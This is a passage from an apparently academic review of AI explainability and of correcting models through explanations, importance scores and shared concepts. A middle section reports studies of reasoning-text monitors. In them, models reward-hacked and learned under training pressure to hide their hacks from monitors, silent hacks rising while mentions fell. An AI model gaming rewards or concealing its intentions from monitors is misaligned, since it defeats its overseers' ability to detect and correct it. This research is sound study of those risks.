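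The models also gave higher numbers than people to most of the other words, including "likely" and "unlikely". People's averages for these two add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. So when a model writes "side effects are unlikely", a person will tend to assume a slightly lower risk than the number the model attaches to the word. Weak evidence suggests that the gap is about two percentage points wider for negative words.

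Some models do not attach a stable number to a word. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that fitted it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, a larger error than if they had answered 50 every time. The numbers also depend on context. Belem and co-authors, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement the model takes to be true, and that people do this much less.

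A model may also use a word differently than its answers about that word suggest. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied use by having GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 include expressions of uncertainty in their answers. They then converted these into numbers with a table of 115 expressions, based on an average of 336 human ratings each. If the models use the words roughly as people do, right answers should get higher numbers than wrong ones.

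The models' words predicted whether their answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's words were a better predictor than two standard methods, one based on the model's internal probabilities and the other on the consistency of its repeated answers. But on the school maths problems that Levy and colleagues also used, GPT-4o's words did worse than chance, so a user who interpreted them as if a person had written them would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

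Duan and colleagues improved the predictions by using records of which answers were right to fit a separate number to each expression for each model. A program can use these numbers to translate a model's hedges automatically, but the user still sees only the word "likely."

### Predicting behaviour from reasoning text

Other studies show that what a model writes can reveal a good deal about what it does. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used one language model to read another's reasoning text during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Reading the reasoning text could be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o effectively monitored o3-mini, a more capable model, so the monitor did not have to be as capable as the model it monitored.

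Reasoning text may be more faithful when a model cannot complete its task without it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study that found this. In one experiment, models had to solve hard science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about a different science. Two Gemini models struggled to hide the real subject from a monitoring model. This is another reason for caution about the school maths experiment, where the models may have had little need for the text.

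A written explanation can also reveal a misunderstanding that a number alone would not. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b once rated "almost certain" at 1 out of 100. Its explanation showed that it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt, quotation marks included. Without the explanation, the rating would have looked like a bizarre interpretation of the phrase. However, asking for an explanation also seems to have caused the mistake, since the model lost track of the task when it had to explain itself.

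These results are compatible with the poor scores in Levy's experiment because the tasks differ. To detect a plan to cheat, a monitor only has to understand the sentence containing the plan. A person who wants to correct the model also has to know which earlier sentence led to the plan and whether deleting the plan would stop the cheating. The readers in both monitoring studies were also language models, which may notice different things than a human user would.

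### How training can change what the text shows

The link between a model's reasoning text and its behaviour can change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The passage gives three figures, each measuring something different.

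| Change during training | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often terms related to hacking appeared, relative to the start |
| Up 26% | Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them |

The model talked about shortcuts 61% less but did not take fewer of them. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring this model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

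The absence of any mention of a hack in the reasoning text had therefore changed in meaning. At the start, a monitor that caught every mention of a hack would have missed about one hack in nine. By the end, it would have missed more than one in three, although the text was still in ordinary English.

The penalty is probably the cause, because the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start of a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. But the affected run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the figures do not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

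OpenAI had seen the same pattern when it applied such pressure on purpose. In *CoT Monitoring*, rewarding models for reasoning that passed the monitor made them more capable and better behaved when the pressure was light. Under enough pressure, they learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) concludes from this that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the method they use to check how it got there, because that would teach the model to defeat the check. Google likewise cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

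The rule creates a problem for explanation-based interaction, where corrections target the explanation. If the system penalises explanations that mention snow, the easiest change may be for the model to stop mentioning snow but keep using it. To avoid this, the system has to check the model's behaviour separately, for example by testing it on photographs of huskies in the snow.

### Should anyone read reasoning text as an explanation?

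Researchers who use reasoning text for monitoring treat it as evidence and do not need it to be a complete account of the computation. They consider it worth reading, and worth protecting from training pressure, as long as it helps to catch misbehaviour that actions alone would not reveal.

Levy and colleagues object to taking models' reasoning text at face value. They describe reasoning models as "a new kind of language-users", which use ordinary words effectively but follow different rules from people. On this view, reading the text carefully can't replace experimenting on it, for example by deleting sentences.

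*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, that both sides look for explanations in the wrong place. It starts from theories of embodied cognition, which hold that people understand things by acting on them rather than by forming an inner picture of them. People understand a hammer by using it, and a description of its handle and head adds little. By the same reasoning, a system is explainable to the extent that it gives people stable ways to probe it, predict what it will do and repair it. An accurate account of its inner workings would not be enough if nobody could act on the account.

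They illustrate this with a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain to send to a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds up

1.0 × abnormal heart trace + 1.0 × raised troponin + 0.5 × age over 65 − 1.0 × clear cause other than the heart,

where troponin is a blood marker of heart damage and each term is 0 or 1. It sends the patient if the total is at least 2. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. When the blood test shows raised troponin, the nurse changes one field and the total becomes 2.5. Everyone can see why the decision changed and what would reverse it.

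The clinic then adds a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies, "It depends on the overall picture." This answer is fluent and may even be medically sound, but the doctor cannot use it to predict the chatbot's next answer. Pafla and colleagues criticize chatbots that offer only conversation, with no lasting set of factors that a user can edit and check. They do not conclude that simple formulas are always better.

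The conversation is invented, so it does not show how often real chatbots behave like this. The staff could also test a chatbot by changing the troponin result in many otherwise identical cases and comparing its recommendations. If it responded consistently, they could learn to predict its recommendations, though from its behaviour rather than its explanations.

In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that people in fields such as law and education should treat a model's text as one possible reading rather than as text with a settled meaning. They have to compare it with alternatives, trace it to its sources and take responsibility for it. Razeghi reserves the word "understanding" for people, who interpret from within a history and can be held to account. This view is compatible with shared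 semantics as defined here, which does not require the model to understand anything. But checking sources works better for a claim about a statute, which anyone can look up, than for a claim about why the model gave an answer, because the only source for that is the model itself.

Pafla and colleagues propose a criterion based on whether people can foresee the effect of an edit, which makes it easier to test on reasoning text. Levy's participants did a simple version of this task when they had to say which deletion would change the next sentence, and by this standard the texts explained very little to them.

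## Trials of correcting models through their importance scores

Whether a correction does what the person intends depends partly on how the system carries it out. In the simplest case, the person edits a number that the model uses directly. With more complicated models, the system has to translate "this should not count" into new training data or a new training objective, which can change the meaning of the correction.

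### An email sorter with adjustable weights

EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of it with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The program had to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting with five examples of each and 1,185 unsorted messages.

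One group of 37 people could improve the sorter only by labelling messages. The other 40 could also see and change the words it relied on. A chart showed how likely each word was to appear in messages on each of the two topics, with one bar per topic. They could drag a bar up or down, delete a word or add a new one. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the sorter's predictions as accurate as possible.

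The sorter was a naive Bayes classifier. For each topic, it multiplies the topic's share of the labelled messages by the probability of each word in the new message, and it picks the topic with the larger result. It estimates the probability of a word in a topic as

(p + F) / (sum of p over all words + sum of F over all words),

where F is how often the word occurs in the topic's labelled messages and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Dragging a bar changes p. Suppose the model knows ten words, which occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and "stanley" accounts for four of these. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 90) = 5%. If a person drags the bar up until p is 6, the probability becomes 10/105, or about 9.5%.

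The person and the model share the meaning of the bar because its height is the number that the model multiplies, so no second method is needed to infer what the person wanted. EluciDebug also adjusts p as people label more messages, so that their edits do not lose influence.

| | Labels only | Labels and words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
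| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

On average, people who could edit words added 34.5 and removed 7.4 of the model's original ten. Each of their actions improved the short-list model about twice as much as an action by people who could only label. The label-only group did better when the model used every word, but it had supplied almost four times as many labels, and it was never ahead after equal numbers of actions.

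In the test of understanding, people answered questions about why the model would sort a message as it did. Those who had used the word chart scored 14.1 out of 16 on questions about words. They had a similar chart during the test and the other group did not, so part of their lead shows only that they could read the chart. On questions about the other half of the calculation, the size of each folder, they scored 1.8 out of 8. The screen explained folder size too, but people could not adjust it by dragging. They seem to have shared meaning with the model almost only about the part they could edit.

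### Correcting an opaque model with altered copies

A person cannot directly lower the weight a neural network gives to "snow." In their overview, Teso and colleagues list two other ways to incorporate a correction of importance scores: changing the training data or adding a term to the training objective.

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced, changes the data. It repeats these steps:

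1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Choose an unlabelled example x, typically one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the person x, the predicted label and a LIME explanation, such as the highlighted snow.
4. If the label is wrong, ask for the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, ask which of the highlighted inputs are irrelevant.
5. For each irrelevant input, make c copies of x that keep the label but change that input. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or the value from another example with the same label.
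6. Add x and the copies to the labelled examples, and start again until the model is good enough or the budget of rounds runs out.

If the person marks three regions and c is 5, the model gets 15 new examples. These examples show that the label stays the same whatever those regions contain.

The choice of new values matters. If every wolf in the data stands in snow, a background taken from another wolf photograph will also be snow. Random pixels break the link between snow and wolves in the copies, but the original photographs still contain it. A flexible network could learn to rely on the animal when the background is noise and on the snow when there is snow.

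Teso and Kersting tested the method on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. In the training pictures, the shade of a grey square in one corner revealed the type of clothing, while in the test pictures the shade was random. Without corrections, the network was right 48% of the time. Adding one copy of each training picture with a random shade in the square raised this to 82%, and further copies took it past 85%. A program supplied the corrections, marking the square perfectly in every training picture. The random shades also matched the variation in the test pictures, which is not true of random pixels in place of snow.

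Another experiment showed that the same correction can affect models differently. The training pictures fitted two rules equally well, and the corrections favoured one of them. A classifier designed to use few inputs moved towards the favoured rule. A similar classifier without that design hardly changed, because it could fit the altered copies while still mixing both rules.

Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, object that CAIPI lets people say what the model should ignore but not that a word should count for more. CAIPI also removes words one at a time, without regard to context, which produces unnatural texts. Their method lets the correction refer to a topic, such as the group "discount", "rates" and "rate", and generates new documents from it. It needed fewer examples than CAIPI to reach high accuracy, though a program again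 simulated the expert.

### From "do not use the snow" to a small gradient

The other approach adds a penalty to the training objective. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the model to minimise

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ × ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)² + λ₂ Σₘ θₘ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- yᵢₖ is 1 if example i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢₖ is the probability the model gives to that class.
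- xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in example i, such as the brightness of one pixel.
- Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the person has marked input j as irrelevant in example i, and 0 otherwise.
- ∂/∂xᵢⱼ is the gradient with respect to that input.
- θₘ is one of the model's parameters.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term rewards right answers. The second, which applies the correction, grows when a slight change to a marked input would change the model's log probabilities. The third keeps the parameters small.

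The person said "do not use the snow", and the system turned this into "have a small gradient at these pixels in this photograph". A small case shows the difference. Let s be the amount of snow in a photograph, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model computes a score for "wolf" as

z = −4 + 40 × [max(0, s − 0.4) − max(0, s − 0.6)].

Two units of an ordinary neural network can compute a score that is flat below 0.4, climbs steeply between 0.4 and 0.6, and is flat above 0.6. The model then turns z into a probability with the usual formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

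| Snow | Score | Gradient of the score | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 98% |

If every training photograph has either very little snow or a lot, the gradient is zero in all of them and so is the penalty. The model then satisfies the correction perfectly even though it depends only on snow. CAIPI would expose this dependence by replacing s in a photograph of a wolf with random values between 0 and 1. The value would be below 0.4 in about four of every ten copies, and the model would classify nearly all of those as huskies with high confidence.

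Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero far from the point where the model changes its answer. They use log probabilities, which prevents this when only the final conversion to a probability levels off, but not when the score itself is flat.

A penalty on written explanations can fail in a similar way. In their 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon, Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty accidentally covered the model's reasoning text. The penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, but the model did not take fewer of them.

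The gradient penalty can still work well. In a test on handwritten digits with grey squares like those in the clothing pictures, accuracy was 55% without corrections and about 96% with them, the same as for digits without squares. The squares had ten shades, one per digit. To use them without being penalized, the network would have needed an output that stayed flat around each shade and changed between shades, which is probably much harder to learn than a single step.

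The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to set. Developers usually tune such settings on held-out data, but held-out photographs from the same source also show wolves in snow, so a model that uses the snow scores well on them. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. If λ₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

### Comparing the methods

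In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six correction methods on images of digits and clothing with added squares, and on photographs of skin lesions. One method, from Schramowski and co-authors' work with images of plants, penalises the coarser GradCAM maps instead of pixel gradients. The table shows test accuracy for five of the methods.

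| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Right for the Better Reasons, another penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| HINT, which rewards using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

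No method was best on every dataset. The best method for digits was the worst for skin lesions, and HINT did not help with clothing. None of the methods improved accuracy on skin lesions.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how strongly explanations still focused on the irrelevant region. On the digits, the gradient penalty cut this score from 23.1% to 0.0% for gradient explanations, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Accuracy had returned to the level for digits without squares, so the network had probably stopped relying on the squares. A user who saw only LIME's highlights might conclude that the system had ignored the correction.

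The skin lesion tests had no such accuracy check because there are no versions of the photographs without the irrelevant regions. One method reduced the score for GradCAM maps from 35.2% to 5.4%, but the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%, so whether the correction seems to have worked depends on which explanation the user sees afterwards.

### When meaningless highlights work as well

If a correction improves a model because of what the person marked, then marking the wrong things should not help. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. People had highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered for the answer. These highlights work like corrections, although people made them without seeing any explanation from the model.

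Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to highlighted regions than to others. Both raised accuracy by eight to ten percentage points on the benchmark VQA-CPv2. The common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets, so a model that has learned to answer a type of question without using the picture does badly.

Shrestha and colleagues retrained the models with reversed highlights, which marked the irrelevant regions, and with random highlights. The model without highlights scored 40.1%.

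| Highlights used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the highlights made no significant difference. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization: the extra penalty made it harder for the model to fit the training data closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76%. The model gave some of its usual answers less often, which helped because the test was designed so that those answers were often wrong. On a version of the data where those answers stayed common, the same methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to about 61%.

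To check this account, they replaced the highlights with a crude penalty that pushed the model towards scoring every answer zero, right or wrong. The model reached 48.9% with the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data.

The human highlights had some effect on which regions the models relied on. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of HINT's right answers and 20% of SCR's. These shares were low, but higher than with the meaningless highlights. The models had learned a little of what people meant, but this had not made them more accurate.

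### Later tests of the same question

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) confirmed part of this result but disputed that it holds generally. In their tests, HINT and SCR generally did no better than training without highlights. Their own method did better, and its advantage disappeared when the highlights were random.

VisFIS uses each highlight in four ways. It trains the model to answer correctly when given only the highlighted regions, to give uncertain answers when given only the rest, to have small importance scores for the rest, and to have scores that resemble the highlights overall. The table shows accuracy on questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

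| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's approach | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random highlights | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The model did worse with random highlights than with none, probably because VisFIS constrains the model more strongly than HINT does. VisFIS trains the model to answer the question from the marked regions alone, which is harmful if the marks are arbitrary.

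Only the VQA-HAT highlights came from people, who used a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture. For CLEVR-XAI's computer-generated scenes, software produced exact outlines of the relevant objects. The program that generated the GQA questions also produced their highlights. Compared with the best result without highlights, VisFIS gained 4.7 percentage points with the exact outlines and 1.9 with the human highlights. The datasets differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if human highlights are noisier or mean something slightly different from "these pixels are sufficient".

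Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned to use the right region. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) examined a test that Ying and colleagues designed. One model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but for two-thirds of those correct answers it had not properly relied on the relevant part of the picture. A model can therefore improve on such a test without using the region people want it to use, or use that region more often without improving. The comparison with random highlights still shows that the content of the highlights mattered to VisFIS, but not that it mattered in the way people intended.

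### Separating a wrong part from a wrong rule

A mark on a picture does not show whether the model has misidentified something or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) use a short dialogue to distinguish these two errors. Their system learns to recognise types of toy truck, such as dump trucks and missile trucks, in computer-generated scenes. It starts with no information about which types exist or which parts define them.

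When the system misclassifies a truck, the teacher asks why, and the system may point to a part it identified as a dumper. If the part is something else, the teacher says so, and the system stores it as a negative example of a dumper. If it is a dumper, the teacher agrees but explains that container trucks have dumpers too and that the difference is the type of cab. The system stores this as a rule.

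One reply changes the component that recognises parts, and the other changes the component that stores rules about trucks. A rejected explanation therefore no longer leaves it unclear whether the answer or the reason was wrong. If the system reports that it cannot explain its answer, the teacher just states the rule.

After the same number of examples, systems that could explain themselves and take such corrections did significantly better than those given only labels or only labels and rules. The advantage was largest when the system started out poor at recognising parts. But the dialogues followed a fixed flowchart and used a small vocabulary of parts, so the trial did not test whether people would keep to these two kinds of reply.

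### Corrections and trust among real users

EluciDebug users' corrections were useful overall, since their sorters improved more per action. Kulesza and colleagues did not report how many edits made the sorter worse. The program has an undo button to reverse them, because earlier studies had found that people's feedback sometimes harms predictions.

With opaque models, designers have mostly allowed for noise in people's corrections without measuring it. Ross and colleagues chose to penalize the model for using the marked inputs rather than delete them, because people may mark them imprecisely. Teso and Kersting suggest giving altered copies less weight if the person is not an expert. The corrections in the study by Pesenti and colleagues were generally good, but they provide little evidence about this noise because the instructions had settled the meaning in advance.

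More complicated explanations may be too hard to check. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, asked two people to judge 100 explanations in the form of cause-and-effect diagrams. They found that 70% of the diagrams repeated information in different places. But comparing all the entries was so demanding that the researchers wrote a rule to detect repetition and used its output in place of human feedback. The resulting system produced 40% fewer repetitions. This shows that it could respond to comments about repetition, but a person might object to many other things.

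The evidence on trust comes from 17 students who watched a machine learn to classify tiny black-and-white pictures. Teso and Kersting showed them three sessions with the same pictures, predictions and labels; only the explanations differed. Six students believed the machine had learned the right rule when it gave no explanations, eleven when its explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and two when they did not.

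The explanations therefore moved trust in the right direction, but none of the students corrected anything. Making corrections could increase trust by giving people a sense of control, or reduce it by drawing attention to errors. EluciDebug's users rated their version more helpful than the other group rated theirs (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6), but both groups were judging the tool, not whether the sorter deserved trust.

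### Why an unfaithful explanation wastes a correction

Suppose the husky classifier relies on the brightness of the sky, but the explanation highlights the snow. The person marks the snow as irrelevant. CAIPI makes copies of the image with different ground, but the classifier already labels them all correctly, so retraining changes almost nothing. The gradient penalty also has little effect because the gradient at the snow was already small, and the classifier continues to rely on the sky.

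The person may also see the same highlight on the next photograph and conclude that the system ignores them. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the thermostat seemed to ignore it.

An unfaithful explanation is also a poor guide to which predictions need correcting. Ying and colleagues compared the model's importance scores with the highlights across four million predictions. When explanations were faithful, the answer was right about 90% of the time if they matched the highlights closely and about 12.5% of the time if they did not match at all. When explanations were unfaithful, the match had almost no relationship with accuracy. These correlations do not show that making explanations more faithful would make corrections more effective.

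An explanation method that is faithful on average can still be wrong about a single prediction, and the user's correction is then wasted. LIME's scores vary between runs, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times per prediction and kept the inputs it selected most often.

### Can corrections help without shared meaning?

The case for saying yes rests on results in which accuracy rose although the model had not learned what the correction was meant to teach. Random highlights, for example, raised accuracy for HINT and SCR. Ying and colleagues found a subtler example when they tested parts of VisFIS separately on the computer-generated scenes. One part penalises importance scores in irrelevant regions, as Ross and colleagues do. Another varies those regions and trains the model to keep its answer, which is closer to CAIPI. Ying and colleagues then measured how often the model's answer stayed the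 same when irrelevant regions came into view.

| Training | Accuracy on the shifted questions | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 77.9% |
| Penalty on importance scores | 38.9% | 76.3% |
| Varying the irrelevant regions | 35.9% | 93.1% |

The penalty made the model more accurate but no less dependent on the regions it was supposed to ignore. Varying the regions made it much less dependent and slightly less accurate. Some of that independence may come from training with hidden regions, since a model trained with random regions hidden and no highlights kept 92.6% of its answers. Even so, someone who judged the two corrections by accuracy would have chosen the penalty, which did not make the model rely less on those regions as requested.

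So corrections can raise a model's score on a particular test without shared meaning. But random highlights helped only on a test that rewarded forgetting the common answers from training, and they lowered the score when the common answers stayed the same. With VisFIS, which makes more use of the highlights' content, random highlights did harm on all three datasets, so a user cannot count on a misunderstood correction to help.

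The successes with grey squares do not settle whether people and machines share the meaning of an explanation, because those corrections left little to misunderstand. The squares covered exactly the pixels that the model should ignore, and a program marked them perfectly. Marking the pixels of a red sports car would not have specified whether the model should ignore the car's colour or its shape. VisFIS comes closer to testing whether the content of a correction matters, but its highlights describe the pictures and are not responses to the model's explanations. In EluciDebug, real users did respond to a real model's explanations, but the formula behind the word bars fixed the bars' meaning in advance.

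## Studies of building a common vocabulary

In most of the correction trials, someone had decided what a mark or a bar meant before the corrections began. Other studies examine how a person and a system can develop a common vocabulary. The person can define concepts for the model or name what the model has already learned. People can also learn a concept from the model or coin a new word for it, and the person and the system can work out a meaning through dialogue.

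### How often two people share a concept

People do not agree perfectly with one another about what concepts mean, so perfect agreement would be an odd standard for machines. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many versions of an everyday concept exist among people. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one politician, then answered them all again. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. A statistical model then grouped people who answered alike, allowing for this amount of inconsistency.

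For animals, two people picked at random had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group, depending on the animal. For politicians, the chance was 13% to 33%. A model that exactly copied one person's concept of a finch could therefore still have a different concept from the next user's.

The measure is strict, though, because two people can disagree about what a finch resembles and still pick out the same birds. In a second experiment with 1,000 people, most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were split on whether seals are graceful. Bird classifiers mostly use visible properties such as wing colour, and people may agree on these more often than these ranges suggest.

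Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would share their answer. They tended to say about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. People who overestimate agreement this much have little reason to check whether a model uses "hooked beak" in the same sense they do.

### How much agreement an exchange needs

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that communication requires compatible concepts, not identical ones. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one person has met only tiny dogs and another only large working dogs. They can tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home without any trouble, although each pictures a different animal. Their concepts would conflict if the first person offered to carry the second person's dog home in a handbag.

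Compatibility is hard to check because someone has to think of cases where the two meanings would differ. Kabbach and Herbelot simulated speakers with different backgrounds by building models of word meaning from different collections of text. They then selected parts of each model to match people's ratings of how similar certain pairs of words are. This nearly always improved the match with the ratings, but it did not reliably make the overall structures of two models more alike. The simulated speakers were only statistics about which words occur together, so the result may not apply to people, but it is still a reason not to infer much from agreement on a short list of test words.

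Machines can also be worse than people at interpreting unexpected words. Kabbach and Herbelot cite research on computer interfaces that people operated by typing verbs. Agreement on which word to use for a function ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 is full agreement, which made such interfaces practically unusable. A program that recognised only "delete" could not interpret "remove", whereas a human assistant might have guessed what it meant.

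### Defining a concept feature by feature

Developers usually teach a model a concept by labelling examples one at a time: this patient has anxiety, that one does not. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, have the person build a definition instead. Their method is for data such as medical records, which count how often each diagnosis or prescription occurs. A concept is a list of features, and it applies to any record that contains at least one of them:

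cⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here xᵢ is how often feature i occurs in the record, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if feature i is on the list for concept j and 0 otherwise.

The person starts each list with one feature, such as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety. The system then proposes further features, which the person accepts or rejects. It finds the 5% of features that would most improve the model's predictions and proposes the one the person seems most likely to accept, based on their earlier decisions about similar features. A doctor might reject an insomnia code for the "anxiety" list even though it would make the predictions more accurate.

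Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on restaurant reviews and on the records of patients with depression. A program simulated the user and accepted any feature on a list the researchers had written. The table shows the results after ten proposals per concept. The rival methods used the same kind of simulated user, which either labelled whole examples or chose words to anchor each topic. The random forest is an opaque model that uses no concepts.

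| Method | Concepts right, reviews | Concepts right, patients | Answers right, reviews | Answers right, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting features | 70.7% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Labelling whole examples | 61.2% | 59.8% | 75.3% | 58.1% |
| Choosing anchor words | 59.6% | 64.8% | 81.1% | 61.1% |
| Random forest | – | – | 93.5% | 67.0% |

Judging features gave the most accurate concepts. Its advantage may be even larger per hour of work, because earlier research found that judging a feature takes much less time than labeling an example. But the readable definitions greatly reduced accuracy on the reviews, and random guessing would be right half the time on either dataset.

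*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, which describes a version of the same method, reports an interview with a psychiatrist who used it to define insomnia, anxiety and overweight. Most decisions were "almost instantaneous". Unlike a simulated user, though, the psychiatrist hesitated over features that were clearly related to the concept but might not be close enough to include, such as type 2 diabetes for overweight. The finished list for overweight included type 2 diabetes and a diabetes drug, so the model could count a slim person with diabetes as overweight. Anyone who reads the list can see this problem, but it would be hidden in a neural network trained on labelled patients.

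Where no such list is possible, the system can at least choose which labels to request. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this for models that score a chatbot's answers on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelling every concept for every pair of answers would be too expensive, so the system requests only the labels estimated to be most informative. It learned the concepts from fewer labels and still predicted which answer people preferred just as well.

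### Concepts with pictures attached

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) defines visual concepts through examples, since nobody can define a concept like "hooked beak" as a list of pixels. The model cuts a picture into parts and matches each part with the most similar stored picture, or prototype. The part then takes on that prototype's concepts. If two prototypes have the label "blue", then "blue" means "looks like this one or that one". A table shows every prototype beside its concepts, so a user can check whether the concepts fit.

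Two steps make the table readable and keep hidden information out of it. The model computes its internal code for each prototype from the prototype's picture alone, so the code cannot contain anything that is not in the picture. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training picture.

A user who finds a mistake can relabel or delete the prototype, which changes how the model treats every later picture. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, so that it might store a picture of a 1 as a "5". Its concept accuracy was about 93%. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised this to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it to 97.8%. The design was about as accurate as a standard concept-based model on the bird photographs of CUB (90.0% of concepts right against 89.9%), but somewhat less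 accurate on celebrity faces (78.5% against 81.3%).

The table shows what the prototypes look like, but not what makes a new picture count as similar to one of them. For CUB, the researchers treated each photograph as a single part, so the example for "hooked beak" is a whole bird and the viewer has to guess which part of the bird matters, the same problem as with the red sports car. A mislabelled digit is unusually easy to spot, and the accuracy figures do not measure how often users would notice subtler mismatches. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives the user more to check.

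### Five people name one network's features

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) kept a neural network's concepts unchanged and asked people to name them. For each of 12 bird species, they compressed a bird classifier's 4,096 internal features into five that gave almost the same predictions. Five people then looked at photographs with highlights showing where the most influential features had responded, sorted the highlights into groups, and named each group.

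The five largely agreed on which highlights they could name. For most species, they left roughly 20% to 40% of the highlights unnamed, often because the highlight fell on the edge of the picture or on an unclear patch of background.

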